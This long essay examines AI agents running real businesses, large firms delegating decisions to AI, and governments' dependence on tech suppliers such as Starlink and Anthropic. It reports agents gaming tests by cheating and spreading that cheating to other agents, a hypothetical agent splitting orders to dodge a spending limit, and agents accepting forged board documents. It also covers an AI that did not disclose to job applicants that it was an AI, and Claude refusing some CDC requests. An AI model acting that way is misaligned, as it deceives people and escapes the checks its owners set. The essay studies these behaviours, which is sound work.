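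The boss seems to have contributed little to this. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thought procedures had helped more, particularly a rule requiring Claudius to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. This fits the success of the simple program in CEO-Bench. It also suggests that one AI may be a weak check on another, at least when both run on similar models and can be persuaded by similar arguments.

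Neither agent noticed that some of its mistakes raised legal problems. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the agents were ready to go ahead until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When a customer reported thefts, Claudius offered to hire him as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. In a company, someone with legal training would normally check such offers before they went out, but here the check depended on whether a colleague happened to be reading the messages.

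Andon Labs had also placed machines elsewhere. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven real machines, six different models, more than 500 customers and just over $14,000 in total sales. That is about $2,000 in sales per machine, so even a machine with good margins would have earned little.

### Who the agent takes orders from

Late in 2025, journalists at The Wall Street Journal tried a similar machine in their newsroom. The business started with $1,000, and one agent ran the machine while another acted as chief executive. Futurism reports that the business was soon ruined after the AI ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Reporters had persuaded the first agent to give goods away. When the chief executive agent tried to stop this, the reporters produced forged board documents suspending its powers, and the agents accepted them.

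Similarly, in the second phase of Anthropic's trial, an employee almost convinced Claudius that a colleague had become chief executive after an informal vote. Company law has clear rules about who may replace a chief executive, but they are of little use if the agent cannot tell a genuine board resolution from a fake. These trials suggest that an AI-run firm could be controlled by outsiders who deceive the AI, as well as by its owners, the AI itself or nobody.

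Both groups of customers were unusually determined to trick the machine, and ordinary shoppers have less time to try. An identity check like a bank's, such as a password that only the real owner knows, would also have stopped the forged documents. But an AI running a business more valuable than a snack machine would attract more skilled impostors.

### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

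In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had a budget of about $100,000, a company card, a phone number, an email address and a view of the shop through its security cameras. It chose the shop's name, decor and stock, which included books, candles and games. It advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and picked two employees, though it did not always tell applicants at the start that it was an AI.

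People still open the doors, unpack deliveries and help customers. Andon Labs signed the three-year lease and legally employs the staff, so it owes them their wages even if Luna spends the whole budget. This protects the workers, but it also means that Luna never bears the full consequences of a bad staffing decision.

The shop does not seem to have found many customers. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays an account by the local news site SFGate, whose reporter visited in September and found no customers, nothing useful to buy and growing losses. One visit is weak evidence about sales, and new gift shops with human managers also often lose money in their first year. But Luna chose the goods, and the shop owes rent even if they don't sell.

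Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in the same month. Its manager, Mona, is an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona had a budget of a little over $21,000 and handled hiring, suppliers, the menu and the work schedule, while human baristas made the coffee. The Associated Press reported in May that the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink but had less than $5,000 of its budget left. Much of the money had gone on one-off opening costs, so the fall in the budget is not a measure of the café's monthly losses. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, an automated news summary, gives sales of 44,000 kronor, which is roughly consistent with the AP's figure, and adds that Mona hosted events and knowingly lost money on one for the publicity.

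Mona's mistakes were mostly about quantities and timing. It ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a very small café, as well as tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu needed. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it missed the bakery's deadline and the café had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also messaged the baristas outside their working hours. A human manager would probably have noticed that there were too many gloves when storing them.

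The café also shows that an AI agent needs a person for official business. Swedes sign contracts and deal with public authorities using a digital identity called BankID, which only people can hold, so a person has to sign for an agent even when the agent has chosen the supplier and agreed the price. The signer can refuse, but someone who signs without reading provides only nominal oversight. A new legal form for AI-managed companies could let the company sign in its own name, though Delaware's draft would still require a human representative.

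### Businesses that agents bought into or started

The AI company Skyfall instead acquired three established businesses, which its agent Steve-001 runs. Established businesses already have customers, so this approach avoids the problem that caused Luna to fail.

It also makes the agent's contribution hard to measure. A business whose monthly revenue rose from $10,000 to $20,000 under an agent might have spent $15,000 on advertising. New owners also tend to invest in a business whoever manages it, and one large order can double a small firm's revenue for a month. A fair test would involve buying more businesses of a similar kind, assigning half of them to the agent at random and comparing profits after a year. With only three businesses, a good or bad result could easily be due to luck.

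The most recent trial was better designed but very short. On 30 November 2026 Andon Labs let Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each start five real online businesses that they devised themselves. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, a website and email, and the agents could create other agents to help. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that the trial allowed no human help and that all fifteen businesses had lost money after 77 hours. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours and a product that customers could not simply get from a chatbot.

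Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists results for individual businesses. Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177. Same Day Funeral Programs made two and lost $503, while a site called Exhibit Volume sold nothing and lost $18. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with no sales and an average loss of $89 per business. It spent only $65 on advertising for each and refused to accept websites' terms of service. An agent that did nothing for three days would have ranked first under this scoring.

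The losses are not surprising, since few human founders make a profit in their first three days. More usefully, the trial showed that the agents could set up working businesses without help, from the idea to the payment page, and that a few strangers paid for what they offered. In February 2025, agents were still losing track of simulated deliveries. Finding enough customers now seems harder than setting up the business, and a longer trial would show whether the agents learn to do it.

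### From a small shop to a large firm

Small businesses are a reasonable place to look for some of an AI manager's weaknesses. An agent that believes a forged board resolution in a newsroom might also believe one in a bank, unless the bank's other systems catch it. A large firm usually has such systems, since its buyers, lawyers and accountants check one another's work, and it can afford more expensive models. On the other hand, a firm that used the same agent in every branch could see one mistake repeated in all of them, which rarely happens with separate human managers. In a thousand cafés, the same mistaken glove order could add up to three million gloves before the first complaint reached headquarters.

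Losses at a gift shop are only weak evidence about whether large firms will hand over decisions to AI, or whether doing so would fail. An established supermarket chain already has customers, suppliers and a brand, so its AI would not need to invent a business or attract its first buyer. The chain could probably survive a mediocre AI manager for years, as it can survive a mediocre human one.

These trials are stronger evidence about the competition Critch described, in which companies with human managers fall behind. Mona has to compete with human-run cafés across Stockholm and has been struggling, and no AI-run business in the trials is known to have driven a human-run rival out of its market. For now, a café owner loses very little by refusing to let an AI run the business. That could change within a few years if agents' results keep improving as quickly as they have in the simulated vending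 machine, though tripling the simulated results may not triple real profits.

None of the trials tested whether owners could keep control of a successful AI manager. Anthropic could end its experiment at any time, and Andon Labs could close its shop at the cost of the remaining rent and some notice pay. Owners have little reason to keep a manager that loses money. Removing an agent would be harder for an owner whose profits it had doubled for three years and whose last human manager had left.

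## Large firms hand operations and decisions to AI, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, large companies gave AI a lot of work, but they were slower than Andon Labs to give it authority to commit the company without a person's approval. The AI laboratories have probably gone furthest, partly because they use their own product in their work.

### Doing the work and making the decision

An insurer that has AI draft letters to customers is automating a task, but it delegates authority only when it lets AI make decisions, such as whether to pay a claim. Job cuts are therefore a poor measure of delegation. Salesforce, a business software company, said in September 2025 that AI agents had helped it cut its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, but an agent that answers customers' questions has little control over what the company sells or charges.

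Software has had authority over purchasing for years. In the 2010s Amazon gave algorithms much of the forecasting and ordering that its retail buyers had done, under a programme known internally as "hands off the wheel". Buyers could still overrule the software, but former employees said the company discouraged it. In a 2021 pilot, Walmart had a chatbot negotiate terms with 89 suppliers in Canada, within limits that Walmart staff had set. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of them.

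In July 2025 Delta Air Lines said that AI was helping to set about 3% of its domestic fares and that it wanted to reach 20% by the end of the year. Some US senators feared that the airline would charge each passenger the most that passenger would pay. Delta denied using personal data to set individual prices and said the system assisted its pricing analysts. An airline has millions of fares on sale at any time, so although the analysts could overrule any fare, they could not review most of them.

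Human review of AI staffing plans still looks substantial. Walmart said in June 2025 that an AI tool had cut the time team leaders spent on shift planning from 90 minutes to 30, which is still long enough to change a plan. A company can also let AI approve requests but not refuse them. The American insurer Lemonade lets AI pay simple claims by itself, but said in 2021 that it never lets AI reject one. A wrong refusal could leave a customer unable to replace a stolen car, whereas the company bears the loss from a wrong payment.

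It is harder to find a large firm that has replaced a whole layer of managers with AI and given the AI their authority. Amazon set out in 2024 to have fewer managers per employee, and in October 2025 it announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts. But its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the cuts were not really driven by AI, at least for the moment. When managers leave, their authority may pass to executives, teams or software, and the number of jobs cut does not show which.

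### What the AI laboratories have delegated

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's employees gain responsibility, a progression that is also useful for judging how far AI has come. New employees carry out tasks that someone else has specified, such as repairing a broken export button. With experience, they get a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and work out the approach themselves. The most senior people decide which problems the team should work on, and only they have much influence over the company's direction.

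AI now writes most of the new code at Anthropic and Google. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted. At Google, AI's share of new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75% by April 2026, and human developers review the AI's code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that Meta wanted agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the end of 2025. Such a target encourages engineers to use agents more without encouraging them to check the results more carefully.

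These shares overstate how much the laboratories have handed over to AI. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found that some parts of AI research were becoming automated but humans remained involved. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. People may also have reviewed the other 12%, since an engineer can approve a change without contributing to it.

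Google DeepMind has also given AI agents something close to a budget. In November 2026 its head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that agents already controlled part of the computing power set aside for developing the next Gemini models and used it to run experiments, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026). Computing power is expensive and scarce, so an agent that chooses one experiment is also deciding against another. Google has not disclosed the agents' share. Kavukcuoglu said that the laboratory was still far from a system that could develop successive models without people, and that it did not intend to give up human supervision completely. Executives could easily take back a small share of the computing power, but this would be harder if agents ran most of the experiments and the researchers no longer knew why the agents had chosen them.

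It is unclear how much this has sped up AI research. Google's October report found no significant end-to-end acceleration. The next month, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both could be true if AI helped greatly with some steps but others still limited overall progress, or if the effect grew during the autumn. The evaluation group METR estimated that benchmark scores at Anthropic had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty, to AI's help with writing code. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report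 and removed the most useful evidence from the public version.

Experts also disagree about how automated research would affect human control. Newman, Khan and colleagues describe two views in *When AI Builds AI*, their report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Some observers expect automation to make AI harder for people to understand and control, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The second view is reasonable as long as researchers choose the experiments, but it is less convincing where agents choose them, because ordinary software tools don't decide what to investigate.

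### Larger firms or smaller ones

AI's effect on firm size matters because a company governs outsiders only if they cannot easily go elsewhere. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist if markets can coordinate people through prices. He answered that using a market has its own costs, since a buyer must find a supplier, agree a price and make a contract. A company avoids many of these bargains by hiring someone who will follow instructions. But managing people is also costly, and it gets harder as a company grows. The company therefore stops growing when doing one more job itself would cost as much as buying it from someone else.

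Friedrich Hayek's essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) helps explain why large organisations are hard to manage. Hayek was answering socialist economists who thought a central board could plan a whole economy. He argued that the board could never gather the knowledge it needed, because much of it is local, out of date within days or hard to put into words. For example, a haulier knows which lorry is coming home half empty this afternoon, and should therefore decide what to load on it. Head offices have the same difficulty gathering knowledge from their branches.

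Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this case for local decisions. It can turn what a branch manager knows into data that headquarters can copy, by learning from sales records, conversations and the habits of skilled workers. It can also process far more of this information than any executive could read. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

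Their model compares a headquarters that owns all the branches with local managers who each own one. Owning a branch gives a manager a stronger reason to put effort into it, since she could keep the branch if she fell out with headquarters. Central ownership makes it easier to run the branches together. If the managers are alike, central ownership creates more value whenever

λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

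Here N is the number of branches and K is the number that headquarters can coordinate. Coordination multiplies the return on a manager's extra effort by λ, and without headquarters she could earn a fraction α of the original, unmultiplied return.

In a chain of 100 cafés where α is 0.2, λ must be above 2.41 if headquarters can coordinate only 50 of them, so coordination would have to more than double the return on effort. If AI lets headquarters coordinate all 100, λ need only be above 1.20. The threshold falls even though the cafés are unchanged, and even if AI gives headquarters no better understanding of any one café than its manager has.

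The model does not specify who makes the decisions at headquarters. If AI can follow 100 cafés at once and no executive can, then moving a decision from a café to headquarters in practice moves it from a manager to the AI. The owners would have more formal control than before, but might know less about how that control was used.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of centralisation in American retailing. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell shops when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. The four largest retailers' market share has grown from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%, though most of this growth came before modern AI and company takeovers also contributed. The economists accept that some decisions may stay local, because past data help little with rare events, such as a burst water main outside one café, and because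 laws or customers may require a human decision.

Coase's reasoning can also lead to the opposite prediction, because AI lowers the cost of using markets as well as the cost of management. Suppose a furniture maker spends $30 managing each delivery by its own drivers and would spend $40 finding, bargaining with and checking an outside carrier. If the deliveries themselves cost the same, it keeps its drivers. If AI then cuts the management cost to $20 and the contracting cost to $10, hiring carriers becomes cheaper, and the company shrinks. AI may also give a two-person workshop legal and accounting help that only large companies used to have on staff.

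Evidence supports both predictions. In 1994 Erik Brynjolfsson and three colleagues found that American industries that invested in information technology later had smaller firms on average. In *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues later found that the technology favours larger firms, because it helps them repeat what works in many branches and markets. The effect was stronger on sales than on employment.

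A firm can therefore dominate its market with few staff. Sales matter more than staff numbers for de facto governance. An online marketplace that handled most of a country's furniture orders could impose its terms on furniture makers whether it had 50 employees or 5,000. With 50, it would also have fewer people who might refuse an improper instruction. Even if AI did produce thousands of tiny furniture firms, they might all have to find their customers through that one marketplace.

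### Forty-two reviewers

The usual safeguard is to have a person check the AI's decisions, but this quickly becomes expensive. Suppose a retail chain's AI approves 10,000 supplier orders a day and a reviewer needs two minutes to check one properly. Checking every order would take about 333 hours a day, or 42 people working eight-hour shifts. A single reviewer would have 2.88 seconds per order, so the oversight would be nominal.

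In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software picked out claims for tests and treatments that did not match the patient's diagnosis, and the doctors signed off the refusals in batches. Cigna replied that the software only sorted claims and was not AI. It also said the reviews took place after patients had received treatment, but those patients could still be billed for it.

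Hiring all 42 reviewers might cost the chain $2 million a year in wages, and a rival that hired four could charge its customers slightly less. Critch's production web involves a stronger form of this competitive pressure. The pressure is weaker where mistakes are expensive, since a chain that lost $10 million a year to bad orders would pay for the reviewers.

Even reviewers with enough time may rarely disagree with the software. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result, but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Hospital doctors, by contrast, overrode between 49% and 96% of computer warnings about drug safety, according to a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, often because the warnings were irrelevant to the patient. People seem to stop paying close attention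 when a system is nearly always right, and also when it interrupts them too often.

Overruling software more often does not always lead to better decisions. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied fifteen companies that began using a test to choose low-skilled service workers. Managers who overruled the test's recommendations more often ended up with workers who left sooner. An overruling rate of 1% could therefore mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking its decisions. A company could test whether its reviewers are paying attention by adding absurd orders to their queue, just as airports project false images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage to see whether screeners notice them.

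People who work with agents every day have begun to check them differently. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had stopped approving every step and watched for signs of trouble instead. This is probably a better use of their attention, but it works only when someone can see the trouble in time to act.

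### Samples and spending limits

The retail chain could check a random sample of orders instead. One reviewer can check 240 a day at two minutes each. If 1% of all orders are bad, the reviewer has about a 91% chance (1 − 0.99^240) of finding at least one on the first day, so the chain would soon learn that something was wrong and could estimate how common the fault was. But sampling is poor at stopping rare faults. If the AI makes only one disastrous order that day, the reviewer has a 2.4% chance of seeing it.

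Spending limits deal better with rare, expensive mistakes. If the AI may approve orders up to $5,000 and 2% of orders are larger, people need to review only 200 a day, which one reviewer can do in under seven hours. The other 9,800 orders could still add up to $49 million a day, so the chain would also need a limit on total spending. An agent could also avoid review by splitting a $20,000 order for shelving into four orders of $5,000.

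A dollar limit does not help when someone else bears the cost of a decision. The ranking change that cost the lamp maker 40% of her sales might have cost the marketplace nothing. For such decisions, a company would need to cap the number of people a change could affect before someone reviewed it, or try the change on a few sellers first.

Firms could also use AI to check AI, since it could read all 10,000 orders carefully at low cost. The AI boss in Project Vend was a weak check, but newer models can be much stricter.

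### Cheating that spreads between agents

Strict checking may not be enough, because agents can learn from work that a reviewer has rejected. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which required a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code to suit a particular test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could therefore honestly fail the faulty test or report it, or it could cheat by deliberately writing code that produced the wrong answer.

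When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and did not see the sentence.

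When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Marking the cheat as rejected reduced copying, but most agents still copied it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the rate from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected work still showed other agents a method that passed the test, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw the cheats in the record went on to cheat.

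Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheat in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share cheating after the same three rounds was 12%.

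The habit did not always carry over to a new problem or a new agent. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a different experiment, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. A company might therefore contain the problem by replacing its agents often and limiting what they pass on.

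The choice of model also matters. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another team found that an earlier Claude model copied such cheats far more often than an OpenAI one, so the ranking may depend on the task. The tests were also unusually harsh because no program could pass them without cheating, whereas a purchasing agent can usually do its job without breaking a rule.

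In the retail chain, an agent might do the equivalent by splitting its $20,000 shelving order into four to stay within the $5,000 limit. If the payment system accepts all four and other agents can read the record, the next agent with a large order has a method and apparent permission to use it. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and warning agents before it is accepted. In one experiment, 20% of agents still cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did so if the record showed that it had already been accepted. The chain could check for split orders before paying any of them. If it did not, the limit might stay in the company's rules long after its agents had stopped following it, even though no owner or agent had decided to drop it.

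## States depend on a few firms' systems, 2022 to 2026

A retail chain whose agents ignore its spending limits mostly loses its own money. The stakes are higher when a company runs a government's email, battlefield communications or AI, because officials may be unable to do without the service for even a few days. Several disputes since 2022 have tested how much power this dependence gives the company. People made nearly all the decisions in these disputes, so these cases mainly show what power an AI could have if such a company let it decide.

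### What a supplier could demand

Dependence gives a firm power over a government when few other firms offer the service, switching takes a long time, an interruption would do serious harm, and the government believes the firm might withdraw. A ministry that buys all its pencils from one company gives that company little power, because it could quickly buy them elsewhere.

Suppose a ministry pays a supplier €50 million a year for the system that handles its benefit payments. Without the system, the ministry would lose €5 million a day, and it would need 200 days to switch suppliers. A sudden withdrawal would therefore cost it €1 billion, twenty times the annual price of the contract. In principle, the supplier could demand any concession that cost the ministry less than €1 billion, such as a higher price or help in blocking a new tax.

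The supplier probably couldn't do this for long. If it doubled its price, the ministry could pay while quietly preparing to leave, which would cost about €27 million extra over the 200 days. A contract requiring 150 days' notice would also help, because the ministry would then go without the system for only 50 days and lose €250 million.

A backup system might cost €20 million a year and cut the interruption to 20 days. It would save €900 million if the supplier withdrew, so on average it would pay for itself if the chance of withdrawal were above roughly 2.2% a year. But in a year when nothing goes wrong, the backup looks like a waste of €20 million, and a finance minister may cancel it.

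The supplier would also lose money by cutting off the ministry. Suppose its other public contracts bring in €2 billion a year. If the cutoff scared away 5% of that business, the supplier would lose €100 million a year on top of the €50 million contract. The ministry might reasonably doubt the threat and refuse to give in. The threat is more believable if the supplier's owner cares about something other than money, or if the supplier's home government could order it to withdraw.

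### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, came close to meeting all these conditions in Ukraine. Two days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, a Ukrainian minister asked Musk for the service, and Musk turned it on within ten hours. The army used it to fly drones and aim artillery, and the government used it to reach state records stored abroad.

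In late September 2022, according to three people who spoke to Reuters (2025), Musk ordered SpaceX to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukrainian troops were trying to retake. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, and a Ukrainian military official blamed the outage for a failed attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav. The three people believed Musk feared a nuclear response from Russia. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but identified no errors, and Musk had written a few months before the report that the company would never do such a thing.

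In a better-known case, Musk said that Starlink had never covered Crimea and that he had refused a request to extend it there. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, had written that Musk switched it off there before a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships, but after Musk's response he conceded that his account was flawed.

If the Kherson report is right, one businessman made a military decision, apparently without an order from any government, and no AI was involved. Ukraine retook Beryslav and Kherson anyway, so the decision did not determine the campaign's outcome. But Ukraine had no way to punish Musk, and its ministers kept praising the service in public. From mid-2023 the Pentagon paid for the coverage, under an agreement that one research firm put at $537 million. Even paid in a single year, that sum would have been less than 6% of Starlink's estimated revenue for 2025, so losing the contract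 would have hurt SpaceX far less than losing the service would have hurt Ukraine.

The American government has reportedly tried to use this dependence itself. *US could cut Ukraine’s access to Starlink internet services over minerals* (Shalal and Roulette) cites three unnamed sources who said American negotiators had raised cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine for access to its minerals. According to Ukrinform's *U.S. may cut Ukraine’s access to Starlink over minerals deal*, the sources said Ukraine had been warned of an imminent shutoff. Musk called the report false. Ukraine signed a minerals agreement in April 2025, but it also wanted American weapons, so it is impossible to tell whether a threat about Starlink made any difference.

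By 2026 Ukraine could get SpaceX to act against Russia. Russian troops had been using Starlink terminals imported through other countries, and by the end of 2025 they were fitting them to attack drones. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), this seemed to spur Ukraine and SpaceX to act. Ukraine's defence minister announced a list of approved terminals, and on 5 February 2026 SpaceX cut off those not registered in Ukraine. OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, reports that Russian units had to rely mainly on traditional communications for several days, and that by 9 February Russia had begun mass deliveries of its own terminals to the front. Ukraine got the cutoff because SpaceX agreed to it, and it still has to ask for other things. PBS reports that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy wants Elon Musk to reconsider keeping Starlink off over Russian territory, where Ukraine's long-range drones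 lose their connection.

Possible replacements for Starlink are much smaller. SpaceX had more than 7,900 satellites in orbit by July 2025, while OneWeb, owned by the French company Eutelsat, had about 650. Eutelsat still said it could match Starlink's coverage and response speed in Europe, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025). A smaller network may be enough for a headquarters, but it is less likely to support thousands of drone crews who all need video at once.

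### The prosecutor's email account

In the Starlink cases it is fairly clear who could cut off service, but people still disagree about who did so at the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries people for war crimes. On 6 February 2025 President Donald Trump ordered sanctions over the court's investigations of Americans and Israelis. The court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, then lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider, according to an Associated Press report that JusticeInfo's *Life under sanctions* summarises.

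The Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked the account. According to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Both statements could be literally true, because disconnecting one official is not the same as ending service to the whole court. Techzine reports that Microsoft stayed in contact with the ICC while the account was being disconnected. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that the company later apologised to a British parliamentary committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence on the case, and maintains that the ICC decided who had access.

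The pressure to disconnect Khan came from Washington, whoever did it. American sanctions generally forbid American companies to serve sanctioned people, so the court may have closed its own prosecutor's account to protect everyone else's email. The United States succeeded only in cutting Khan off from that account. He had a new address, and the court kept working. Nobody has suggested that AI made the decision.

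The incident worried other European customers. Fortune reported that Microsoft had already promised to fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. The promise has some value, since American judges do overrule presidents, but a lawsuit can take months, and a European ministry would need its email in the meantime.

### Fifteen hours without Amazon's servers

A government can also lose a service by accident. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, a fault began at Amazon's cloud computing centres in northern Virginia. Users of the messaging app Signal, several British banks and Britain's tax authority had trouble for some or all of the next fifteen hours.

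Amazon attributed the failure to two copies of a program that maintained the internet address of one of its databases. Each copy could apply a plan listing the servers the address should lead to. One copy was running late and applied an old plan over a newer one. The other copy then deleted old plans, including the one now in use. This left the address leading to no servers, and engineers had to correct it by hand because the software could not. The database was back within about three hours, but many other Amazon services depended on it and took longer to recover. Amazon switched the program off worldwide until it could fix the flaw.

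Ordinary automation caused this outage, without any AI, and no state was in a dispute over it. An accident also costs much less than a deliberate withdrawal, because a supplier that has made a mistake works hard to restore the service. For the ministry in the example, a 15-hour outage would cost about €3 million, compared with €1 billion for a 200-day withdrawal.

A worse accident happened in May 2024, when software deleted the cloud systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members, because a Google employee had left a setting blank. UniSuper had kept backups with another provider, and members could log in again about a week later.

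### Claude at the Pentagon

The fullest test of a supplier's power began as a dispute between the US defence department and Anthropic over contract terms. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, under terms that prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

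That autumn the department asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law had not been written for what AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept.

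He threatened to have the department label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a category Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. His alternative was to use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. The judge later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as indispensable.

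Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and gave departments that needed time to switch six months to do so. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

The two sides disagree about how much power Anthropic had. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, warned in a memo that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once it runs on the department's systems, and cannot see what soldiers ask it. The two limits were contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Michael also said Anthropic had wanted the department to call for permission in real time. The judge found that this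 referred to an offer to allow exceptions to the two limits.

Replacing Claude took slightly longer than the 200 days in the example. Michael said in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department had planned to finish by the end of August, but Claude was built into several systems. It had stopped using Anthropic's products by 5 October, 220 days after Trump's order, according to a BBC story cited in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026).

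But €5 million a day was not at stake, because Claude kept working throughout and Anthropic had offered to help with the move. The department also had substitutes. On 31 August it added Grok and ChatGPT to an AI platform that already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Michael said soldiers preferred the new models, which he could be expected to say. He also admitted that relying on a single model from any company had been a mistake.

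Courts have disagreed over the government's punishment of Anthropic. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its criticism, although the department was free to choose another supplier. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld, by two votes to one, a second designation made under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

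Katsas's fear makes more sense for the next model than for one already installed. Anthropic can't alter a deployed Claude model, but it decides how to train the replacement, and a model trained to refuse certain tasks would still refuse them on military computers. The department tests each new model before using it, but tests can miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances. Something similar happened by accident in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the CDC, America's public health agency. Those refusals are the closest thing to a decision by AI in the record of this dispute. Anthropic and its partners then arranged suitable access for the agency.

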